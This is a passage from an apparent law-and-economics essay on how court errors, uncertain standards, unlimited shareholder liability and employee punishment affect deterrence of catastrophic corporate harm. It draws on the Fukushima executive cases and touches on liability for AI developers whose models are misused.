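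These figures assume that every manager stands trial. If trials follow only disasters, a careful manager is much less likely to go to prison. At the example firm, the chief executive has a 0.6% chance of prison if he skips the precaution (60% of 1.0%) and a 0.02% chance if he buys it (10% of 0.2%). The precaution therefore cuts his risk by 0.58 percentage points, but would cut it by a full point if courts made no mistakes. Mistaken acquittals account for almost all of the difference.

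Even if a careful chief executive's risk is only one in 5,000, many of the people convicted could be innocent. The share depends on how many firms are careful. If half of all firms buy the precaution, about 3% of convicted executives would be innocent. If 95% buy it, the share rises to 39%, because most of the firms that could have an accident are then careful ones. Courts may also err more often after a disaster, when it is easy to mistake a precaution that failed for one that was never adequate.

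### When the standard is unclear

Some errors happen because the law is vague. Negligence law requires "reasonable" care, and a company often learns what that means only when a court rules on its conduct. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, Calfee and Craswell showed that this uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much.

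When courts can misjudge how careful a company was, a careless company may escape liability, which reduces its reason to be careful. But each extra bit of care also improves a company's chance of persuading the court, which gives it a reason to take more care than is worthwhile. Earlier models of deterrence mostly left out this second effect because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended only on how hard the authorities tried.

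In Calfee and Craswell's example, a railway's sparks might set fire to neighbouring fields, which would do $10m of damage. The railway can buy basic or advanced equipment to stop the sparks. Court A pays close attention to the railway's care. It finds negligence every time if the railway bought nothing, 70% of the time if it bought the basic equipment and 10% of the time if it bought the advanced equipment. Court B is erratic and finds negligence 40%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively.

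| Equipment | Price | Chance of a fire | Cost to society | Cost to the railway under court A | Cost to the railway under court B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1m | $1m | $400,000 |
| Basic | $300,000 | 4% | $700,000 | $580,000 | $420,000 |
| Advanced | $500,000 | 3.5% | $850,000 | $535,000 | $570,000 |

The basic equipment is best for society. Under court A the railway buys the advanced kind, and under court B it buys nothing.

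The usual rule of dividing the harm by the probability of punishment sets damages too high under both courts. Court A finds against users of basic equipment 70% of the time, so the rule would raise damages by 43%. That would make the advanced equipment still more attractive, whereas cutting damages by a quarter would lead the railway to the right choice. Under court B, damages do need to rise, but doubling them is enough, and the usual rule would more than triple them. Calfee and Craswell found that when courts charge a negligent company for all the harm it did, the right multiplier is always smaller than the usual one and can be below one.

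They also considered a company that pays only for the harm beyond what due care would have caused. A slight breach then costs it almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a safety margin, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care. Prison sentences, by contrast, usually encourage excessive caution, because a manager who falls just short of the standard may be imprisoned for years. Sentences that started low and rose with the seriousness of the breach would reduce that caution.

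Excessive caution will not lead the example firm to buy its precaution, which costs twice what the firm could save by escaping liability altogether. But its executives could go to prison and do not pay the full price of the precaution, so they might be too cautious. They might delay useful products or commission reports mainly to have something to show a future court.

A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, examines how much companies comply when the law is uncertain, rather than what level of deterrence would be ideal. It finds that they tend to comply more when the law is clearer, and that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. If so, a regulator can improve compliance a good deal just by explaining what it expects.

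### Stealing ten euros

The effect of mistaken convictions is hard to measure outside a laboratory. A rise in convictions may mean that crime has risen, that courts are convicting more innocent people, or that fewer guilty people are escaping. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, avoided this problem by setting the error rates themselves in two experiments with 192 undergraduates at the University of Milan–Bicocca.

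In the main version, each student had €10 and could take another €10 from an anonymous stranger. A check followed, and anyone it flagged as a thief paid a €10 fine. The students knew beforehand how often the check would be wrong.

In the first experiment, 48 students made this choice under several error rates:

| Wrongful acquittals | Wrongful convictions | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
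| 50% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |

Both errors greatly increased theft. Png's model predicts the same effect in all three rows with errors, since stealing was worth €5 more than honesty on average in each. The results in those rows were close, though theft was slightly more common with wrongful convictions. The difference was larger in the second experiment, in which 144 other students each made a single decision. The theft rate was 75.0% with wrongful acquittals and 91.7% with wrongful convictions.

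This is probably because students with less money had more to gain from €10. With wrongful convictions, a thief was sure of €10, while an honest student had an even chance of ending up with nothing. With wrongful acquittals, an honest student was sure of €10, while a thief had an even chance of €20. Someone who dislikes risk cares more about avoiding €0 than about reaching €20.

Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by changing the starting sums to nothing for some students and €20 for others, so that the money now mattered more under the error where it had mattered less. The theft rates also reversed, to 94.4% with wrongful acquittals and 77.8% with wrongful convictions. Resentment at unjust punishment did not seem to make students steal more, or at least not enough for the experiment to detect.

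The experiment shows that people respond to both kinds of error, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the design. The fine exactly cancelled the gain from stealing, so any error made theft profitable. With a €30 fine and the same 50% error rate, stealing would have cost students €5 on average, and many would probably have stayed honest. A severe penalty can therefore deter people even when errors are frequent. The subjects were also students risking small sums, a very different situation from that of executives facing prison.

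### Errors that cannot be refunded

If a court fines an innocent person and the mistake comes to light, the state can return the money with interest. It can also compensate someone it wrongly imprisoned, but it can't give back the time he served, and that loss grows with the length of the sentence.

A wrongful acquittal weakens deterrence, but unlike a wrongful conviction, it saves the expense of a prison term. Posner, quoted by Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), concluded that one mistaken conviction probably does as much damage as several mistaken acquittals. Rizzolli and Saraceno showed that the high cost of punishment is enough to justify a bias towards acquittal, even if the suffering of the innocent gets no special weight. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, also suggest that wrongful convictions may harm deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, and give this as a reason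 for criminal courts to demand stronger proof than civil courts.

Suppose a stricter standard of proof lowers the conviction rate for careless managers from 60% to 45%, and for careful ones from 10% to 2%. The gap between them falls from 50 points to 43, which weakens the incentive to be careful by about a seventh, while wrongful convictions fall by four-fifths. That trade is probably worth making if the penalty is ten years in prison, but it may not be if the penalty is a fine that the managers can pay. Legislators can make a similar trade by requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, as current bills to imprison AI executives do.

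In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, courts' errors do not justify shorter sentences. As with fines, the state can raise the penalty and catch proportionately fewer people, and innocent people then serve no more time in total. But a state cannot sensibly choose to investigate fewer $10tn disasters. The argument also fails for people who mind the later years of a sentence less than the first ones, as many executives probably do. For fines, Polinsky and Shavell accept that errors can justify a lower penalty, because people who obey the law usually far outnumber those who break it and, if they dislike risk, the chance of a heavy fine by mistake is a burden on all of them.

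### Harm with several possible causes

A court may know how careful a company was and still not know whether the company caused the harm. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, gave the example of a lung cancer that might be due to medical X-rays, smoking or discharges from a chemical plant. He found that a threshold probability of causation for liability, such as 50%, can distort incentives.

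Suppose 100 people living near a plant develop lung cancer each year, and 70 of them would have done so anyway, but nobody can tell which 70. The chance that the plant caused any given patient's cancer is 30%, so under a 50% threshold the plant never pays, although it causes 30 cancers a year. If it polluted more and caused 60 of every 100 cancers, it would pay for all 100.

A court could instead make the plant pay 30% of each patient's loss. The total would equal the harm from the 30 cancers the plant caused. Pelled's *All-or-Nothing, or Something* offers a general theory of such proportional liability. Some legal doctrines already allow it in private disputes, but most verdicts still give the claimant everything or nothing.

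Proportional liability does not carry over easily to prison. In principle, a court that is 30% sure of a defendant's guilt could impose 30% of the usual sentence, and the threat of punishment would be right on average. But courts using this rule would knowingly imprison many innocent people, which the criminal standard of proof exists to prevent. Criminal law therefore keeps a threshold, much higher than civil law's, so uncertainty about causes weakens the threat of prison more than it weakens the threat of damages.

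Some confusion over causes may do less damage to incentives than Png's model implies. Rizzolli and Stanca report Henrik Lando's argument about mistakes of identity, in which a crime did happen but the court blames the wrong person. A thief can be blamed for someone else's theft as easily as an honest person can, so the risk gives neither of them a reason to steal. The same applies if a court might blame one company for a rival's accident, provided that being careful would not protect it from the mistake. The mistake would still punish an innocent party and let the responsible company go free.

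### The Tokyo Electric cases

Courts can judge the same precautions differently, as they did after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of up to 15 metres struck the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. A government assessment in 2002 had warned of large earthquakes off that coast and, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres. The company had not built defences against a wave of that size.

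Both a criminal case and a civil one turned on whether the company's leaders should have acted on that warning.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal | Acquits three former executives |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, civil | Orders four former executives to pay ¥13.32tn ($97bn) |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal | Upholds the acquittals |
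| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal | Makes the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, civil | Overturns the order to pay |

In the civil case, 48 shareholders sued on the company's behalf, arguing that the executives could have prevented the disaster by acting on the research, for example by putting an emergency power source on higher ground (AFP, *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned*, 2025). The defendants replied that nobody could have predicted the risk. The main dispute was over how credible the 2002 assessment was (Johnston, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*, 2022). The district court sided with the shareholders. The award was thought to be the largest in a Japanese civil case (AFP, *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses*,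 2025), and came to about ¥3.3tn for each executive, far more than any of them could have paid.

The High Court disagreed in 2025. It held that the tsunami had not been foreseeable and that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Three months before the ruling, the Supreme Court had ended the criminal manslaughter case, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

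The stricter standard of proof in criminal law could explain why the executives won the criminal case and lost the first civil one, but not why two civil courts disagreed. The civil judges differed over how seriously a sensible manager should have taken an uncertain forecast of an event that had never happened at that plant. An executive who read the assessment in 2002 could not have known which view a court would take two decades later.

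Rare disasters make this kind of disagreement likely. Courts can judge a lorry driver's speed against thousands of crashes, but they have no such record for a disaster that has never happened, and the evidence is usually a forecast that other experts dispute. If a manager expects that dispute to get him acquitted, the law gives him little reason to spend money on precautions. The acquittals may have been correct, but these cases show that the outcome was hard to predict. That is enough to weaken the incentive if extra precautions would not have improved a manager's chances of acquittal much.

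Regulators could remove much of the doubt by deciding in advance which forecasts companies must act on. If the Japanese regulator had ordered the company to protect against a 15-metre wave by a certain date, a court would mainly have had to decide whether it complied. In both the 2022 ruling and its reversal, judges had to set that standard after the fact.

The company's own liability was easier to establish, because Japanese law makes a nuclear plant's operator pay for an accident without proof of fault. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that high courts ordered Tokyo Electric to compensate evacuees but found the government not liable, and that the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine such cases in January 2026. Strict liability avoids arguments over whether an accident was foreseeable, though it is better suited to damages than to prison sentences.

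### Harm through somebody else's use of a model

Everyone agreed on where the radiation at Fukushima came from, but if a criminal used an AI model to help him make a weapon or attack a computer network, a court would also have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the model.

Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance of succeeding on his own and a 6% chance with an AI model's help. If he succeeds with that help, the chance that he needed it is one in three. A civil court that requires more than 50% would never hold the developer liable, even though its model is responsible for a third of the successful attacks of this kind. The developer would be liable only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chances. No law puts a figure on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but if it means 90% certainty, the model would have to raise his chances at least tenfold. If a rival's model would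 have helped him just as much, the developer can also argue that its own made no difference.

Those figures cover only causation. Prosecutors would also have to show that the developer should have foreseen this use and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped it. Tokyo Electric's executives won on foreseeability even though tsunamis are a familiar danger for coastal plants, and a new kind of attack would usually be harder to foresee.

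*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts let a jury decide a claim against a developer without further evidence of carelessness if its model behaves in a way that closely resembles a serious human wrong or clearly falls short of what people may legitimately expect. Fewer careless developers would escape liability, but more careful ones would be found liable. That may be acceptable when the penalty is damages, but it would be much harder to defend when the penalty is prison. The proposal would also do little to settle whether an attacker needed the model.

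If the law penalized the missing safeguard, a prosecutor would have to prove only what the developer did and what the rules required, not that the developer caused harm. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that penalties for harm have an advantage when the expected harm is hard to calculate but the actual harm is easy to see. For a dangerous AI model, the expected harm is hard to calculate beforehand, and the cause of any harm may be hard to prove afterwards.

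Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. If a court asks what an executive could have foreseen, an internal study that predicted the disaster is evidence against him. The threat of prison would discourage investigation and disclosure further, unless the law also penalized a failure to investigate. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate for the most capable AI systems, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check beforehand whether developers are studying the dangers properly.

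## Making shareholders pay beyond their investment, from 1991

One reason to look for more money before turning to prison is that a court can refund a fine imposed on the wrong person but can't give back years in prison. The owners of a bankrupt company often have money that limited liability lets them keep. In 1991 two American law professors, Hansmann and Kraakman, proposed ending that protection for torts, the wrongs for which victims can sue for damages, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*.

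Under their rule, the company pays first. If its assets run out, each shareholder owes part of the remaining damages in proportion to his shares, with no upper limit. The company's lenders and suppliers get no such claim on shareholders, because they can examine its finances before dealing with it and charge for the risk, which the neighbours of a chemical plant cannot do.

Claims exceeding a company's value were already a practical problem. Asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven major firms since 1982. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7bn, most of its value, into a trust for victims, which ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Hansmann and Kraakman suspected that bankruptcies understated the problem. If a company worth $3bn does $10bn of harm, the victims may settle for $2.5bn because they could never collect more than $3bn, and the company avoids bankruptcy.

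### Proportional or joint liability

Partners in an ordinary partnership are jointly liable, so a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one of them. Hansmann and Kraakman compared this rule with proportional liability, using the example of a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5% and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. If a fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200m, the investor owes $200m under joint liability and $10m, or 5% of the excess, under proportional liability.

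Joint liability collects more in this case, and it gives the investor a strong reason to check the hotel's insurance. But it works badly for a publicly traded company. Each shareholder's risk would depend on how rich the others were, so he would have to keep track of their wealth. He also couldn't reduce his risk by spreading his money over many companies, because any one of them might cost him everything. Under the proportional rule, a share carries the same expected bill for every owner who can pay it, so the market can set a single price for it. But nobody covers for the shareholders who cannot pay.

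The Bhopal disaster illustrates how the rule would divide damages among shareholders. If a court had ordered Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, which had about $63m, to pay India's whole $3.3bn claim, the American parent would have owed 50.9% of the remainder. That is about $1.65bn, three and a half times what it actually paid. Insurers run by the Indian government held 24% of the shares and would have owed about $780m to victims whom the same government represented.

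### Fixing the date

Shares change hands every day, so the law must specify which shareholders are liable. If liability fell on whoever held shares when the court gave judgment, shareholders could sell to people with no money during the case. Holding liable those who owned shares on the day of the harm would prevent that, but some harms don't happen on a single day. Asbestos injured people over ten or twenty years, and a court would have to trace everyone who had owned a share in that time.

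Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that liability fall on whoever held shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims file their claims, when managers first learn that claims are highly likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. At Bhopal, lawyers filed the first suit four days after the leak, so a rule based only on the filing date would have given shareholders four days to sell and escape liability. Under the proposed rule, anyone who sold after the managers knew would still owe their part, and the buyer would owe nothing. Managers could announce the date, and if they chose one that was too late, a court could set an earlier one.

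A person who held shares while the company was careless and sold before anyone knew would escape liability. In theory he has already paid, because buyers who understood the danger would have given him less for the shares. This argument is less convincing when only people inside the company know of the danger.

The date that determines which shareholders are liable also creates a conflict once an accident has begun. People who buy shares afterwards lose nothing if the harm grows, while the earlier shareholders may owe trillions more. Hansmann and Kraakman saw the same conflict over legal settlements, which new owners might obstruct, and proposed requiring managers to protect the earlier shareholders.

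### How the threat would reach managers

Shareholders in a large public company seldom decide on its precautions. Hansmann and Kraakman relied on the share price to make the risk matter to the people who do. If all the example firm's shareholders could pay in full, they would face an expected loss of $100bn without the precaution and $20bn with it. Buying the precaution for $10bn would raise the value of the shares by $70bn, or 14% of the firm's assets. Executives who own shares would gain along with the other shareholders.

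As with insurance, this works only if outsiders can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Hansmann and Kraakman expected investors to demand more information about safety, and insurers and analysts to supply it. That is plausible for oil tankers, but less so for hazards that only the firm's own engineers understand.

They also argued that the rule would help even if managers ignored it. Investors would pay less for shares in dangerous companies, so fewer such companies could raise money. That would reduce excessive dangerous activity, but it would not make those managers take more care.

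Hansmann and Kraakman rejected the common complaint that people without control over a company should not pay for what it does. They argued that the complaint would also excuse losses that shareholders already bear. If a company worth $2bn does $3bn of harm, its shareholders lose the first $2bn however little control they had, so lack of control cannot be a reason to spare them only the last $1bn. This answer is hard to fault as a point about incentives, but it doesn't address how much risk an ordinary saver ought to bear.

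### What the example firm would do

The example firm's precaution costs $10bn and cuts the risk by 0.8 percentage points, so the firm buys it only if the firm and its owners together stand to lose more than $1.25tn ($10bn divided by 0.008). The firm has $500bn, so shareholders would have to be liable for another $750bn. The table assumes strict liability and certain detection.

| What shareholders pay after a $10tn disaster | Total loss to the firm and its owners | Saving from the $10bn precaution |
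|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their shares | $500bn | $4bn |
| As much again as their shares were worth | $1tn | $8bn |
| Twice as much again | $1.5tn | $12bn |
| Their full part, but only from holders of 60% of the shares | $6.2tn | $49.6bn |
| Their full part, from every holder | $10tn | $80bn |

The rule would work even if few shareholders paid. The unpaid harm is $9.5tn, so holders of about 8% of the shares would supply the missing $750bn if they paid in full. But each shareholder would owe $19 for every $1 of shares, and could pay that in full only if the shares made up no more than 5% of their wealth.

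Even if liability reached $1.25tn, the firm could still take up activities it should avoid, because it would bear less than half of their cost to society.

### Moving the shares out of reach

The 8% figure assumes that managers care about the losses of all their shareholders. If managers follow the share price instead, the investors who set that price matter more. Grundfest (1992) argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* that the shares of dangerous companies would move to investors whom courts could not reach.

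The example firm shows how strong that pull could be. If the firm doesn't take the precaution, a shareholder who can be sued faces an average extra cost of 19 cents for each dollar of shares (1.0% of $19). A 1% stake of about $5bn is therefore worth $950m more to an investor who will never pay. Grundfest expected both kinds of investor to use other financial contracts to restore their previous mix of investments. The rule would then change who owned the shares but not how the company behaved.

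*Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) identified four ways to avoid shareholder liability in Grundfest's argument. A company could replace most of its shares with securities that behave like shares, such as bonds that convert into them. An investment fund could hold the risky shares and raise money by selling only debt and options. Small investors might owe too little to be worth pursuing, and foreign investors might live where courts refuse to enforce the judgment.

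They thought courts could deal with the first two by treating the substitutes as shares. They added that replacing even 90% of a company's shares might save nothing, because the remaining shareholders' personal wealth would still be exposed. This answers the problem well for moderate harms but poorly for the example firm. If only $50bn of its shares remained, their holders would owe $190 for each dollar invested, and very few could pay.

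Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article also considered the danger that hazardous firms would be sold to owners with little else to lose. Such a buyer would need enough money to buy the business but too little to compensate its victims, as well as the skill to run it and a tolerance for bankruptcy. They doubted that many such buyers existed. For a $10tn harm, though, every individual who owns a large part of the firm fits this description, because nobody has a fortune that large.

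Enforcing judgments against foreign investors was the hardest problem. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested that in risky industries at least 60% of a company's shares should belong to American residents, to large institutions with assets in America, or to investors from countries that had agreed to enforce the judgments. A company could instead buy a very large amount of insurance. They admitted that the 60% figure was arbitrary. The table shows that 60% would be ample for the example firm if those holders could pay, but the share price would reflect the full risk only if those holders also set the price.

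### Collecting from thousands of people

The other main objection was the cost of collection. Hansmann and Kraakman had argued that any state could adopt the rule. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, argued that existing rules on which defendants a court has power over would prevent a single American state from doing so, though she showed how a federal law might do it. Hansmann and Kraakman were not persuaded, but they suggested that federal law could make collection cheaper by bringing all the claims from a disaster into one court, barring shareholders from rearguing the case, and charging the cost of collection to those who refused to pay.

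Their 1991 article had pointed out that bankruptcy trustees already collect from thousands of debtors, and that institutions held 45% of American shares. A few hundred large shareholders might pay most of the money.

Later critics proposed simpler rules. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, proposed a tax on limited liability, which avoids the need to find shareholders after a disaster. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would make whoever controlled a company at the time of a tort liable for it, whether or not they owned shares. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands, and moving shares abroad would not protect the controller. But the proposal would not collect the many small payments from shareholders that make a very large sum possible. Victims of the example firm could collect $1.25tn only if its controllers had $750bn of their own.

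### Savers with a small stake

Most shareholders are passive. They own shares through a pension or a fund and may not know which companies they hold. Hansmann and Kraakman guessed that even a catastrophic judgment would seldom be more than five times a public company's value. At five times, a saver with $100,000 and 5% of it in the company would owe $25,000. An institution with 0.2% of its money there would owe 1% of its assets, which is within the market's ordinary movement.

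Those reassurances depend on the multiple of five, but at the example firm the unpaid harm is 19 times the firm's assets. The same saver would lose his $5,000 of shares and owe another $95,000, which together are everything he has. An institution with 0.2% of its money in the firm would lose 4% of it, and one with 1% would lose 20%.

The proposal included some protection for shareholders. A diversified fund would usually pay the damages itself, and its investors would owe money only if it could not. Hansmann and Kraakman leaned towards exempting members of diversified pension funds even then. They also wanted the rule to apply only to claims filed two years or more after its adoption, so that people with a few large holdings could diversify first. Insurers might also sell liability cover to small investors, much as they sell life insurance to airline passengers.

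Investors who wanted to spread the risk would find large stakes in dangerous companies less attractive, so fewer would hold enough shares to make watching the managers worthwhile. Hansmann and Kraakman thought this loss would be small compared with the gain from making companies bear the cost of their torts.

### What happened when shareholders were liable

Unlimited liability was once common. By 1844 England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders, each of whom was liable for all the company's debts. In America, Massachusetts adopted limited liability only in 1830 and Rhode Island only in 1849. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that neither state seemed to fall behind neighbours that had adopted it earlier.

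California is the closest precedent for their proposal. Its shareholders had unlimited liability, each in proportion to their holding, from 1849 until the state changed the law between 1929 and 1931. If that liability had been a heavy burden, removing it should have raised share prices. Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, found no evidence that it did. Weinstein (2005), in *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers*, concluded that lawyers had wanted the change.

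The result counts against the fear that unlimited liability would cripple the stock market. But a liability that investors hardly noticed may not have made managers more careful. Most of the debts at stake were ordinary business debts, since torts large enough to bankrupt a public company were rare. According to *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008), American Express kept unlimited liability until 1965 and was apparently the last publicly traded American firm to have it.

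Banks offer a second precedent. Until the 1930s, federal law and most states imposed double liability on bank shareholders. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares. Courts developed a procedure to get one judgment against all the shareholders, which other states had to accept, and a shareholder could dispute little more than how many shares he held. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that courts had little difficulty defeating shareholders' attempts to escape liability. This is evidence that collection is possible, though the sums were at most equal to what shareholders had put in. Double liability would not be enough to make the example firm take the precaution, because it would raise the saving to $8bn, which is $2bn less than the precaution's price.

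The economist Bodenhorn found that double liability at early American banks was associated with more concentrated shareholdings but had little effect on how easily people could sell their shares. It also raised the price of bank debt, presumably because lenders felt safer. After a regulatory change increased shareholders' liability, banks borrowed more relative to their own capital, which may have offset some of the added safety.

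Investment banks moved in the opposite direction when they gave up partnerships, whose partners were personally liable, for limited liability. *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* found that they then took on riskier business, selling shares for more uncertain, growth-oriented companies and bonds with lower credit ratings. The quality of the companies they backed did not decline, so the extra risk was not necessarily careless. A Cato Institute research brief (2018) described the evidence on banks that went public as largely anecdotal, drawn from few cases and from a time of general deregulation. Partners also ran their banks themselves, so their behaviour is better evidence about executives with personal fortunes at risk than about savers with a few shares.

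### Shareholders' money or executives' time

The argument for replacing prison with fines also applies to shareholders. If money from shareholders can replace a year of prison without weakening deterrence, a court should take the money, because the payment is only a transfer. Collection, lawsuits and schemes to hide wealth use up some of it, but they would have to waste a great deal to cancel the advantage. Hansmann and Kraakman thought criminal penalties for managers might be necessary for serious offences that are hard to detect, but far too costly to replace the company's ordinary liability.

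If holders of 60% of the example firm's shares paid in full, victims would receive $6.2tn of their $10tn in losses, compared with $500bn under limited liability. A prison sentence would not increase their compensation in either case.

Prison is better than shareholder liability at punishing the people who made the decision. Shareholder liability falls on pensioners and index funds, and it influences managers only through the share price, if at all. A third possibility is to make managers pay. Glynn's *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* argued for taking seriously the idea of holding top officers liable for their companies' torts. Hansmann and Kraakman had already objected that a manager facing a bill far beyond his means might resign, or might accept a very high salary and take the risk, since he could never pay. Imprisonment avoids that difficulty because a manager who cannot pay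 can still be locked up.

Prison and shareholder liability both deter less when people can escape the court's reach, and shareholders can escape it much more easily. Warren Anderson had to stay out of India for the rest of his life, whereas an investor only has to sell his shares in time. But a court can hold shareholders liable without deciding what an executive should have foreseen, the question that made the Tokyo Electric cases unpredictable.

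A bill to shareholders can also keep rising for as long as they have money, whereas the prison term in the earlier example reached its maximum at $300bn of harm. That restores a reason to limit an accident that has already used up the firm's assets. Stopping the harm at $500bn instead of $10tn would cost $2bn and save the reachable 60% of shareholders $5.7tn. However, managers would have to act for those shareholders, not for whoever had bought the shares since the accident.

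Shareholders' wealth is also limited, and a great disaster would reduce it. Shareholders who together owed $9.5tn would have to sell other shares and property at the same time, at falling prices, and the disaster might have damaged many of the companies they owned. If the harm were $100tn and the firm and its owners could pay $10tn, victims would bear 90% of the loss. The firm would spend up to $80bn on a precaution that cut the risk by 0.8 points, although it would be worth $800bn to society. The threat of prison could make executives more willing to spend the difference, but a life sentence is the same for a $100tn disaster as for a $300bn one, and it would not compensate victims for the unpaid 90%.

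## When to punish employees as well as the firm, from 1992

A company can cut a careless engineer's bonus or dismiss him. If it pays for all the harm its staff do, it has good reason to use those powers, and the state may not need to punish the engineer. But American courts were already jailing more individuals for environmental offences, and the Environmental Protection Agency's criminal referrals to the Department of Justice rose from none in 1981 to 60 in 1989.

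Two articles worked out when it makes economic sense to punish employees as well as the firm. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, compared fines on a company with fines on its employees, and then considered jail. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked what the state can add by fining or jailing employees when the company is already liable for all the harm.

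### Why a solvent firm can do the punishing

Segerson and Tietenberg imagined a manager in charge of a hazard such as waste disposal. The harm an accident does depends on his care and on senior managers' decisions about how much to produce or spend on safety.

If the state fines only the company, for the full harm, and the company can see how careful the manager is, it can pay him less when his carelessness raises the expected fine. He then takes as much care as if he paid the fine himself. If the state instead fines only the manager, he will want a higher salary to cover the risk, and a still higher one if the company expands, so the company ends up paying for the danger its decisions create. Either fine produces the right amount of care and production. Fining both for the full harm would lead to too much precaution, because each would also bear the other's fine through the salary.

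This works only if pay adjusts freely, the state sets the fine correctly, and both parties can afford it. Pay often cannot adjust. Pollution may come to light years after the manager has left, nobody may be able to trace a spill to one person, or a union contract may fix wages in advance. Segerson and Tietenberg found that the right target then depends on what pay can still reflect:

| What the manager's pay can reflect | Who should face the fine |
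|---|---|
| His care and the company's decisions | Either |
| The company's decisions only | The manager |
| His care only | The company |
| Neither | Both |

### What a firm can take from its staff

Polinsky and Shavell concentrated on a different obstacle, the limit on how much a company can take from an employee. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if he is careful. Being careful costs him $2,000 in effort but prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so he should be careful.

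The company is liable for the $500,000 and wants its employee to be careful, but the worst it can do after an accident is withhold his pay. To attract someone who requires at least $30,000 net of the cost of his effort, it offers $32,323 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. Net of effort, he receives $30,000 on average if he is careful and $31,030 if he is careless, so he is careless.

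A 3-percentage-point cut in the probability of an accident is worth $2,000 to the employee only if he would lose at least about $66,667 in an accident. The company could raise his pay to that level, called an efficiency wage, to give him more to lose. But its wages and expected liability would then total $71,000, compared with $50,000 if it tolerates his carelessness. The company therefore lets him be careless, even though it pays for all the harm.

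If the state can also fine him $100,000 after an accident, the company has to raise his pay to $33,333 to cover the risk. He then becomes careful, because carelessness would leave him with only $28,000 on average. Since the company pays part of his fine through the higher salary, Polinsky and Shavell would cut the company's own liability to $400,000. Its total cost falls from $50,000 to $37,000, so a company that cannot control its staff gains when the state punishes them.

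The argument depends on the state being able to take more from an employee than the company can. Polinsky and Shavell reason that an employee has a strong motive to borrow from relatives to pay a criminal fine, because courts can jail people who do not pay. A company that sues him has to find his assets first, and he seldom risks jail if he fails to pay.

In another of their examples, an accident would do $1m of harm and the job is worth $50,000 to the employee. The company can get him to take the right amount of care only if it can collect $939,000 from him on top of his wages. They doubted that a company could collect several million dollars from many senior executives, and the captain of a supertanker can cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage.

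An employee may also expect to escape blame inside the company, perhaps because he can hide what he did or worked in a team. The company would then need an even harsher penalty to make up for the cases it misses. Fining the company for more than the harm usually does not help, since it already wants its staff to be careful.

### Adding prison

Suppose the state can collect only $10,000 from the employee in the example, and he would pay $2,000 to avoid each month in prison. If the law punishes him after any accident, a fine of $10,000 and a 12-month term are just enough to make him careful. If it punishes him only when he was careless, a term of about eight months is enough, and he serves no time if he is careful.

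Polinsky and Shavell wanted a fault rule for employees because it gives them a stronger reason to be careful, as it did the example firm's chief executive. They still wanted strict liability for the company. Otherwise the company would not pay for accidents that happen even when employees are careful, so it would charge too little for its product and customers would buy too much.

Segerson and Tietenberg found a further problem with imprisoning people regardless of fault, which arises when an employee can choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. A longer sentence increases his loss from an accident, but it increases society's loss by at least as much, because his suffering is part of society's loss. Society's loss also includes the harm and the cost of the prison, so it stays larger than his. Only a large loss of reputation, which they did not count as a cost to society,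 could make his loss as large. Imprisoning only employees who were at fault avoids the problem.

Under a fault rule, the sentence has to outweigh what the employee gains by being careless, after allowing for the chance that he is never punished, so it does not need to rise with the harm. A short sentence might be enough to deter a salaried manager who saves himself some trouble, even if the harm is enormous, while deterring an executive with a large shareholding might take a much longer one. The law would still need graded sentences for decisions that affect how large a disaster becomes.

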